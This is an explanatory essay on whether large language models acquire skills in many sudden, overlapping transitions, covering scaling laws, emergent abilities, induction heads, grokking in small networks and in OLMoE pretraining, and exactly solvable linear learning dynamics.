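# Whether Large Models Learn Many Capabilities in Simultaneous Sudden Transitions, and What That Means for Predicting Capability Jumps

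## The smooth loss curve and the puzzle of sudden skills

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. In its initial training, called pretraining, the network practices this on a very large body of text, mostly seeing each passage once. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) to improve its predictions slightly. Over a whole run, the average error falls along a curve so regular that engineers extrapolate it before they commit money to a bigger model. But accuracy on some skills, such as adding three-digit numbers, stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. One proposed explanation is that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small, sudden improvements, with many of them under way at any moment.

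### Tokens, loss and the record of a run

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they can be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was one half, 2.3 nats if it was one in ten, and 4.6 nats if it was one in a hundred. A model that gave every token in that vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats on each token.

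Aggregate loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens in a test text. Every token counts equally, whether it is a comma or the last digit of a sum.

Each adjustment of the weights is one training step. Developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, which they can test later. If two checkpoints are far apart, a skill that grows steadily between them will look as if it appeared suddenly. A run also depends on chance, because the weights start out random and the order of the texts is often random too. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices. To learn whether a skill arrives at a predictable moment, researchers therefore need to train the same model several times with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training was largely stable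 across these runs, with some exceptions.

Researchers plot progress against either training or scale, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion. The training axis follows one model from checkpoint to checkpoint. The scale axis compares different finished models, ordered by size, amount of training data or computation. A jump on the scale axis means that one finished model can do something a smaller one cannot. It does not show whether the larger model learned the skill suddenly or gradually during training.

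### The scaling law

On both axes aggregate loss falls roughly as a power law, and the name for this regularity is a scaling law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write it in a form that serves for either axis:

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

Here a is the quantity being scaled, which may be training steps, tokens of data, or parameters, and L(a) is the aggregate loss at that quantity. E is the floor, the loss that remains however large a becomes. Part of it comes from language itself, since the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The term k·a^(−α) is the part of the loss that increasing a can still remove. The coefficient k sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Each doubling of a multiplies this term by 2^(−α). The loss above the floor is a straight line when plotted against a with logarithmic scales on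 both axes.

The exponents are small, so the loss falls slowly with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found α of about 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. They fitted curves without a floor term, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. On these curves, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters. Some of their trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, extended the trend in computation by two more orders of magnitude, with little or no departure from it.

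The numbers are quite different for a single run. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to training curves, the loss is the sum of a floor, which depends on the model's size, and a term that shrinks as a power of the number of steps (corrected for batch size), with an exponent of about 0.76. Training for two and a half times as many steps halves the part of the loss above the floor. The loss of a model of fixed size therefore falls quickly and then levels off near its floor, which is lower for larger models.

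The loss curve is smooth over a long stretch of training, but not at the start. Kaplan and colleagues' training fit holds only after an initial transient, and *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) describes an abrupt slowdown early in training, at many model sizes, where the curve on logarithmic axes bends from one nearly straight segment into another.

Researchers also haven't settled why the law holds. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have since offered a theory for the case where the amount of training data limits performance. They predict the exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly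 uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding context lengthens. Their predictions matched the results of models they trained on two small text collections. A derivation like this can succeed without showing whether the model learns each regularity gradually or suddenly.

### Skills that appeared suddenly

In 2022 two papers drew attention to how poorly the smooth loss curve predicted particular skills. One of them, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), argued that a large model's loss is predictable but its specific capabilities are not. Its clearest example was three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model got 8%, and the 175-billion model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher family showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice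 exam across 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%. Every model under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, and the 280-billion model scored 60%.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases. They call an ability emergent when small models lack it and large ones have it. Performance stays near chance until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above chance. Many of their examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks that 450 researchers put together, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* On most of those tasks, performance improved steadily with model size.

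Flat scores across model sizes can mislead people trying to predict whether a larger model will gain a skill. This happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected the network's design or training objective and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, a larger model of much the same kind as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the major design changes they had suggested.

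These results come from models of 2020 to 2022, and they have two weaknesses as evidence of suddenness. First, the data points are sparse. Wei and colleagues put GPT-3's threshold for three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, where accuracy was 8%, but the next model in the family was more than thirteen times as large, so the shape of the curve between them is unknown. Second, the thresholds vary between model families. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance where GPT-3 at 175 billion and Google's earlier LaMDA at 137 billion had not, perhaps because of better data. A threshold therefore depends on both the skill and the training recipe. Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps are an artifact of strict scoring, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeats Wei and colleagues' definition alongside this objection.

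Even if at least some of the jumps are real, they don't contradict the smooth curve, because a jump can be too small to notice in the aggregate loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 3 nats to zero. Aggregate loss falls by 0.00003 nats. For a model with an aggregate loss of 3 nats, doubling the parameters lowers that loss by about 0.15 nats, five thousand times as much. Ganguli and colleagues compared the situation to weather, where a single day is much harder to predict than a seasonal average.

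### Circuits, transitions and the conjecture

Averaging explains how a skill learned suddenly could go unnoticed in the loss curve. The central conjecture goes much further, and explaining it requires two terms.

A circuit is a group of network components that together carry out one identifiable computation. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the best-studied example, which consists of two attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, in a later layer, uses those records to find the token that followed the current one the last time it appeared, and raises the predicted probability of that token coming next. If a rare surname appears early in a passage and its first syllable appears again later, the circuit predicts the rest of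 the name.

In a transition, the loss on some skill or subset of the data plateaus, falls quickly, then plateaus again. Several authors call this a phase change or a breakthrough. The two-head circuit produces one. To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss on the 50th token of a passage with its loss on the 500th. The difference was under 0.15 nats before about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of the run. The heads formed during the same period. Single-layer networks, which cannot link two heads in sequence, never formed the circuit or showed the jump.

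The shift was large enough to leave a visible bump in aggregate loss, the only one the researchers found. Most skills could not produce one; the researchers remarked that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Predictions of some individual tokens also got worse during the shift. For example, after "Mrs Dursley" had appeared twice, the model became less likely to predict "Mrs Potter". So even this transition was the net effect of many small gains and some losses.

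In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who were studying how very small networks learn arithmetic, speculated that any specific circuit forms in a sudden transition. On their account, a large model contains many circuits that form at different points in training, so its smooth loss curve is an average over many small transitions. They also speculated that the scaling laws might follow from the statistics of the whole population of circuits.

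They expected circuits to form abruptly because each part is of little use without the others. In the two-head circuit, training therefore does little to build either head at first. Once a crude version of one head exists, improving the other starts to reduce the loss, which in turn makes the first more useful. Learning speeds up, then levels off when the circuit is complete and there is little left to gain. This argument applies to skills that need several parts working together, and gives much less reason to expect a jump in something like the memory of an isolated fact.

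Their own demonstration used a tiny one-layer network trained to add pairs of five-digit numbers, whose sums have six digits once a leading 0 or 1 is included. The total loss fell along a bumpy curve. When they split it into six parts, one for each digit of the answer, each part showed its own separate transition. Fifteen-digit addition gave sixteen transitions. Another toy task, which required ten independent rules of equal difficulty, gave ten transitions, but they happened at about the same time and the total loss curve looked less bumpy.

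This is good evidence that the total loss can hide separate transitions, but it is weak evidence about language models. Six or sixteen transitions still leave visible bumps, so we can only extrapolate that thousands or millions would produce a smooth curve. A smooth curve isn't evidence of sudden transitions either, because a model that learned every skill gradually would also have one. Nanda and Lieberum also cited the emergent abilities of larger models as support, but that finding compares models of different sizes, while their claim is about changes during one model's training. Nanda later wrote that the idea needed much more evidence from real models.

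Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training but that a single loss figure hides them. Wang and colleagues have followed individual tokens through the training of models with up to 6 billion parameters.

Three questions remain. The first is whether the conjecture is true of real language models, or whether many skills improve gradually even when measured separately from the average. The second is in what sense transitions happen simultaneously, if they are common. They might fall at the same step, as in the ten-rule task, overlap but have different centres, or follow one another too closely for the gaps to show in the total. The third is what a forecaster could do with the answer. A law for the sum of a million transitions might be very useful for predicting next year's loss but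 no help in predicting when a model will learn to add.

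## What grokking is, and whether it happens in pretraining

Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture grew out of their work on grokking in small networks. A network groks when it masters its training examples early but only much later handles examples it hasn't seen. People now also use the word loosely for almost any sudden improvement, but a network can go through a sharp transition without grokking in the strict sense. A model has little opportunity to grok in that sense during pretraining, because it sees most texts only once.

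### The examples first, the rule much later

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the blanks of mathematical tables. One table held the results of division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap around. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn what a symbol meant only from the equations it appeared in. The researchers trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the rest.

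The network got nearly all the training equations right in under 1,000 steps. On the held-back equations, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Its loss on those equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall again. At the researchers' usual 512 equations per step, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training set.

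In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023), Miller, O'Neill and Bui define grokking as reaching near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples long after reaching it on the training examples. This definition requires a fixed training set that the model can fit and held-out examples of the same task, but the late improvement doesn't have to be abrupt. Miller and colleagues also observed grokking in linear regression, which has no multi-part circuits to assemble, so a long delay does not prove that a circuit has formed.

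The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found long delays mainly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise in the time allowed. On a table of permutations, when the training set held 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-back equations rose at closer to the same time.

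### How one network learned to add modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a network that had grokked and worked out what it was computing. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The one-layer network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and was tested on the rest. Each step used the whole training set, so one step was one epoch, or complete pass through the data. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

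The network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The network represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. It then combines the two inputs with the standard trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

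These give the point at the angle of the sum. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c by rotating back by wc:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other. But at any single frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish reliably. So the network added up the scores at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The correct answer scores 1 at all five, while a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency tends to score badly at another.

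When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did worse than guessing, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. Networks trained with four other seeds used the same method with different frequencies. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found more than one method for modular addition, identifying two simple algorithms that networks can learn.

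With the algorithm known, the researchers could go back to earlier checkpoints and look for it. They used two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies, and it falls as the rotation circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the output keeps everything except those frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies and survive the removal, so excluded loss rises only when the network starts to rely on the circuit. The two measures divided the run into three phases:

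| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network kept getting the training pairs right but gradually changed how it did so. Test loss stayed high because the memorised material still interfered with the answers to unseen pairs. Test accuracy jumped after the circuit had formed, during cleanup, when the network removed the memorised material.

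Nanda and colleagues concluded that the mechanism behind grokking develops gradually. The rotation circuit grew over roughly 8,000 epochs, but anyone watching only test accuracy would have dated it to the end of that period. This matters for the conjecture about language models because whether a skill appears to arrive suddenly can depend on what researchers measure.

These measures are less useful for prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, points out that researchers typically derive them from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come. Across their five seeds, memorisation always ended by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

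### A transition, limited data and regularisation

Nanda and colleagues proposed that grokking happens when a transition is combined with limited data and regularisation. The transition makes the model slow to start learning the general solution, and limited data makes memorising a workable alternative. Regularisation is any pressure towards simpler solutions. Here it was weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it continues to help lower the loss.

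The network grokked when the training set contained 30–50% of the pairs. With 60% or more it generalised straight away, and with 10% or 20% it still hadn't generalised after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay, it memorised the training pairs and never formed the circuit. Replacing weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking.

The five-digit addition task described earlier shows most clearly that sudden transitions can happen without grokking. The network trained on freshly generated sums, and with ten billion possible pairs, it almost never saw the same one twice. Training loss and test loss were the same throughout, so there was no grokking, but each digit still had its own transition. When the researchers limited the network to 700 sums, it grokked. They got the same contrast on a task where the network continues a repeated sequence,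 which it solves with the two-head circuit that Olsson and colleagues found in language models. The network learned this task in a sharp transition without grokking when it trained on fresh data, and it grokked when limited to 512 examples.

Training settings can also create or remove the delay, so it isn't a fixed property of the skill. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on image, language and molecule tasks and eliminated it on mathematical ones.

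Power and colleagues' million-step run fits the recipe badly because it used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in the optimisation can act as a hidden form of regularisation in such runs.

### Why a network gives up a solution that works

A network that has memorised its training set already has a very low training loss, so it isn't obvious why it should change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the change by the cost of each solution. A network's output scores, called logits, become probabilities, and larger logits mean more confident answers. Once the answers are right, more confidence lowers the loss further. Larger logits usually need larger weights, however, and weight decay penalises those. The network minimises

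L = L_pred + α·½‖θ‖²

where L_pred is the prediction loss, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights and α sets the strength of the decay. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When a memorising circuit and a more efficient general circuit both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower L by strengthening the general one and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the general circuit is also slower to learn.

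Varma and colleagues first checked this in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that gave correct answers on all inputs and another that was correct only on the training examples. When the general table was more efficient but learned more slowly, the test loss fell late. The test loss never fell when they made the general table less efficient, and it fell without delay when they let both tables learn equally fast.

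The more impressive evidence comes from predictions about the amount of training data. The memorising circuit has to store each additional training example, while a general circuit handles new examples without storing anything more. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if it continued training on a set smaller than this. It did, and they call this ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero around a threshold that did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

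They also suspected that networks trained on datasets near the critical size might generalize only partly, with both circuits contributing. Of 200 runs on modular addition, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them at 83% test accuracy. This is weaker support because the theory allowed for such cases but didn't require them.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking can occur without weight decay. They also say grokking is sharp on these small tasks because there are only two groups of circuits, one learned quickly but inefficient, the other learned slowly but efficient. Predicting text, by contrast, draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to vary widely in speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define when no single circuit can fit the training data.

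### Little room for a gap in pretraining

In near single-pass training, almost every batch is new to the model, so the loss computed on each batch, before the weights update, measures performance on unseen text. Memorising a passage helps little if the passage never appears again. The experiments with fresh sums and repeated sequences had the same conditions, and they produced transitions without grokking. Strict grokking might still happen on parts of a corpus that repeat many times, but it's unlikely to be how a language model learns most of its skills.

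Anyone who wants to look for grokking in ordinary pretraining must therefore redefine it. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) compare the model's loss on samples of its training text with its scores on benchmark questions. They count it as grokking when benchmark performance starts to surge long after the loss on related text has levelled off. Their looser description in the abstract of an earlier version, *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), required only that test performance keep improving after the training loss had converged.

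### The search in OLMoE

Li and colleagues studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of the model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In the version published at ICLR, *Grokking in Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2026), the checkpoints run from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, about 120,000 steps apart.

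They covered mathematics, code, commonsense questions and organic chemistry. For each domain, they report using 10,000 samples of OLMoE's training text and 10,000 benchmark items. They discarded the 10% of benchmark items that the model was most likely to have seen in training.

A text sample counted as memorised from step t* if, at that checkpoint and every later one, its average loss per token was at most ε and within δ of its final value. δ was 0.05, and ε was set separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the samples qualified before the last checkpoint.

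The raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so the researchers lightly fine-tuned the model before each benchmark test. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, and made three passes through a set of instructions and answers. For mathematics, the set consisted of worked problems.

The number of memorised samples grew throughout training, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after many samples had been memorised. Mathematics and code required many more memorised samples than commonsense and chemistry did. Li and colleagues concluded that global grokking, where a model memorises most of the data together and later improves on most test items together, "cannot be found in LLM pretraining". They argue that grokking is local and happens at different times for different groups of data.

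To show this, they grouped the text samples by the checkpoint at which they became memorised, and the benchmark items by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. They then matched each group of texts with a group of benchmark items on similar subjects, using an algorithm that maximised the overall similarity of the pairs. They present four pairs from mathematics:

| Text memorised at step | Benchmark answers stable from step | Delay in steps | Delay in checkpoints |
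|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 1 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 3 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 3 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 4 |

Li and colleagues read the growing delays as a sign that harder material takes longer both to memorise and to generalise from.

They also looked for a change inside the model that might explain the delay. They recorded each text's pathway through the network, meaning the experts it used most in each layer. They then compared pathways by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. Early in training, nearly all texts had similar pathways. The pathways then diverged, but after the texts counted as memorised, those of texts in the same domain grew more alike again. The early layers changed most, while in the last layer the pathways moved further apart. By a second measure, individual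 texts' pathways also became smoother from one layer to the next after the loss had levelled off.

Both measures tracked benchmark accuracy closely across the four domains, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 for pathway distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for smoothness. Training and validation loss tracked it much less well, and the sign of their correlations varied from domain to domain. Li and colleagues propose using the pathway measures to monitor a model's progress with little extra computation and without running benchmarks.

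### Whether the OLMoE results show grokking

"Memorised" doesn't have its usual meaning in this work. In a robustness check on the chemistry data, Li and colleagues used values of ε from 1.5 to 2.0 nats. At that limit, the model typically gives a text's actual next tokens a probability of 14–22%, which is far too low for it to recite the text. By step 5,000, the model had done less than 0.5% of the training it would have had by the last checkpoint, so it had probably never seen most of the samples that counted as memorised at that step.

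Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text may converge before the model trains on that text, and that earlier work might have called this generalisation. If so, the delay is between two kinds of generalisation, predicting ordinary mathematical text and answering mathematical questions. It would be surprising if a model learned both at once, because it can predict most of the words on a web page about algebra without being able to solve an equation.

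The grouping method also shapes the curves. A text sample enters a group only if its loss stays nearly constant from that group's checkpoint on, so the group's loss must level off there. A benchmark item enters a group only if the model answers it correctly from that group's checkpoint on. If the model had also answered it correctly at the previous checkpoint, the item would normally belong to an earlier group, so the group's average accuracy must jump at its checkpoint however the model learned.

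This effect would produce a jump even if a coin toss decided whether the model got each of 10,000 items right at each of ten checkpoints. About 310 items would be wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the last four, so their combined accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% at the seventh, though the model had learned nothing. Li and colleagues' rule allows one later error, which softens the jump only slightly. Real answers aren't coin tosses, and many of the items that met the rule surely did reflect learning, but the jump in the group's curve can't show whether that learning was sudden.

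The delays are also weak evidence. The researchers concentrated on texts memorised early, so benchmark items had far more room to stabilise after those texts than before them. If each of the first nine checkpoints had a benchmark group and the pairing were random, all four delays would be positive about one time in five. The trend towards longer delays is based on four gaps of one, three, three and four checkpoints.

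Ten checkpoints are too few to show that a change was abrupt, because a steady rise over 100,000 steps could fit between two of them. OLMoE's developers released a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so a much finer test is possible. It would need to track benchmark items chosen before seeing when the model got them right.

Fine-tuning adds another uncertainty. A checkpoint's score depends on both what the model had already learned and how much it gained from the three passes of fine-tuning, so a late rise in the mathematics score might partly reflect a growing ability to learn from worked problems. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of dimensions that LoRA could adjust, the correlations on commonsense questions barely changed. The exact LoRA setting therefore probably doesn't explain the results, but this test doesn't separate earlier learning from gains during fine-tuning.

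The pathway results are better supported as a description of the model. Li and colleagues varied the cut-offs for memorisation and for choosing experts, and routes within a domain still converged. Routes for mathematics and code did not converge with each other, which is evidence against a general drift in routing. Changes in how evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

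The link to benchmark scores is much less secure. The correlations use only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and the reported rank correlations are consistent with about five checkpoints. With so few points, almost anything that changes steadily during training, including the step number, will correlate strongly with a rising score. The paper's mathematical argument doesn't establish the link either, because it connects simpler routing to better generalisation in a one-layer model whose router stays fixed, whereas the paper found that the routes in OLMoE change.

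The evidence against a single moment when the whole model begins to generalise is more convincing than the evidence for local grokking. Samples met the loss criterion at many different checkpoints, and the benchmark scores in the four domains did not all rise together, which is hard to reconcile with a single transition. But this pattern would appear whether many skills improved suddenly at different times or each improved gradually at its own pace.

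## Three meanings of learning many things at once

A model may learn skills that improve at different points in a run over periods that mostly overlap, or it may learn them one after another. Saying that a model learns many things "at once" could mean that these periods overlap, or it could be the stronger claim that the model acquires many skills at the same step.

These claims can be distinguished by the centre and width of each skill's transition. The centre is the step at which the loss on that skill has completed half its fall, and the width is the number of steps the fall takes. Loss curves bend gradually at both ends, so the width depends on a convention, such as counting the steps between 10% and 90% of the fall. Synchronised transitions have the same centre. Overlapping transitions have different centres but happen partly at the same time. Sequential transitions each finish before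 the next begins. Learning is concurrent when many transitions overlap, even if no two are synchronised.

Researchers also need a way to count skills, and they can't do so from timing alone. Kangaslahti and colleagues group pieces of text whose losses change at the same time, assuming that these depend on the same breakthrough. They point out that this could merge two distinct concepts that appear together. If a model happened to learn French spelling and chess notation at the same step, a researcher who looked only at timing would count them as one skill.

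### How many transitions are under way

The number of transitions under way at time t is roughly

K(t) ≈ N·p(t)·w

where N is the number of skills, p(t) is the density of learning times (the fraction of all centres that fall in each step around t), and w is the width of a transition. About N·p(t) transitions begin at each step, and each lasts w steps. The same arithmetic gives the number of customers in a shop, which is the number who arrive per minute times the minutes each one stays. If K is much larger than one, transitions overlap. If it is well below one, they mostly run in sequence, with gaps between them.

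Suppose that a model learns 10,000 skills, each of which lowers aggregate loss by 0.0001 nat, so that together they lower it by 1 nat. If the centres lie evenly over 100,000 steps, one falls every ten steps. The table compares wide transitions with narrow ones, and both with a case where every centre coincides:

| Centres | Width | Under way at once | Aggregate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 1,000 steps | about 100 | falls 0.01 nat per 1,000 steps |
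| Evenly spread | 10 steps | about 1 | falls 0.01 nat per 1,000 steps |
| All at step 50,000 | 1,000 steps | 10,000, then none | flat, then a cliff of 1 nat, then flat |

(The formula doesn't apply to the last row, because it assumes that p(t) hardly changes over the width of a transition.)

A smooth aggregate curve is therefore strong evidence against the idea that all skills arrive together. It doesn't show whether the transitions overlap or happen one after another, because its slope depends only on how many transitions finish per step and how much each one contributes.

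In principle, the roughness of the loss curve gives a little more information about how long transitions last. If their centres fell at random instead of at even intervals, the loss would still drop by about 0.001 nat in a typical stretch of 100 steps. That drop would vary between stretches by about 0.0003 nat if transitions lasted 10 steps, and by about 0.0001 nat if they lasted 1,000. But the random choice of training texts also makes the loss fluctuate, probably by enough to hide this difference.

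A smooth loss curve also doesn't rule out small groups of skills being learned at the same time. If the 10,000 skills arrived in groups of ten, each group would lower the loss by 0.001 nat, a step too small to notice on an ordinary plot. Only groups of hundreds or thousands would produce visible steps.

### Parallel learning that finishes in turn

A network can learn a skill in a burst even when training pushes it steadily in the right direction. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives the clearest demonstration, by solving the equations for a very simple network. The network has an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and it is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies and adds. It can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but it learns differently from one.

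Saxe and colleagues broke the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, which they call modes. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how strongly inputs and outputs correlate along that pattern. In the simplest case, the network represents a mode by the product of two numbers, a for the first layer of weights and b for the second. Training has to bring u = ab from a small starting value u₀ up to s. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce the error, changes them at the rates

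da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

with time measured in suitable units. Each number grows in proportion to the other. If they start equal, their product obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of about 2s, but the increases are at first too small to notice. A mode of strength 1 that starts at 0.001 needs about nine doublings to reach one half, and after the first five it is still at only 3% of its final value. Growth is fastest at the halfway point, then slows as the remaining error s − u shrinks, which makes the curve S-shaped.

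The second layer of weights creates both the plateau and the differences in timing. With only one layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u. Learning would be fastest at the start, and a network starting from zero would reach the halfway point of every mode at the same moment, regardless of the mode's strength.

Solving the two-layer equation for u = s/2 gives the time at which a mode is half-learned:

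t = ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s)

Stronger modes therefore arrive sooner. The next table gives the times for three modes, first with a starting value of 0.001 and then with 0.000001, which Saxe and colleagues used in one of their simulations:

| Strength s | Half-learned, u₀ = 0.001 | 10% to 90%, u₀ = 0.001 | Half-learned, u₀ = 0.000001 | 10% to 90%, u₀ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.4–4.6 | 6.9 | 5.8–8.0 |
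| 0.5 | 6.2 | 4.0–8.4 | 13.1 | 10.9–15.3 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 6.6–15.4 | 24.9 | 20.5–29.3 |

All three modes start growing at time zero and none affects the others, but they finish one after another. With the larger starting value, neighbouring transitions overlap a little. With the smaller one, each transition ends before the next visibly begins, so entirely parallel learning looks strictly sequential. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes these networks as learning "mode by mode", which fairly describes the order in which modes finish but could mislead a reader about when they start.

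The overlap returns when many modes have similar strengths. If 10,000 modes had strengths spread evenly between 0.25 and 1, and each started at 0.001, about 5,700 would be between 10% and 90% complete at time 6.2. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) solved a related model in which each skill is a separate component. They derived both the sudden appearance of single skills and a scaling law for the total loss.

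The equations depend on a special starting point, where the weights already line up with the modes and the modes don't compete. To check how much this matters, Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks that started from small random weights. The curves stayed close to the formula, with some delay. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. A language model departs much further from the theory than either of these networks.

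Progress on one task can depend on finishing another, even when the tasks are unrelated. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a "Domino effect" in a small network trained on two independent puzzles, one appearing ten times as often as the other. The network began to make rapid progress on the rarer puzzle only after it had finished learning the common one. Neither puzzle was a prerequisite for the other, so the order must have come from the way they shared the network or its training. A plot of the two losses could look much like a plot of two modes in Saxe and colleagues' model, but in that model, removing the first mode would not change when the second is learned.

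### Parts that depend on one another

The two numbers a and b are a miniature version of the explanation that Nanda and Lieberum gave for circuits, in which each part is of little use until the other exists. A slightly larger toy problem shows when this explanation should hold. Suppose that a model has to reproduce a 100-by-100 table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. It has two adjustable lists of 100 numbers, x and y, and its guess for each entry is xᵢyⱼ. For squared error, gradient descent changes x at the rate

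dx/dt = a(b·y) − x|y|²

The first term pulls x towards the correct list a, and its strength depends on b·y, which measures how well y already matches b. The second term shrinks every part of x. The equation for y is the same, with x and y swapped and a and b swapped. Two random lists of 100 numbers hardly match, so at first the pull is weak and shrinkage dominates. The loss dips slightly as the random starting values fade, then plateaus while the correct parts of x and y slowly strengthen each other, and finally drops.

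An attention head should be even slower, because all four of its matrices have to be roughly right before it does anything useful.

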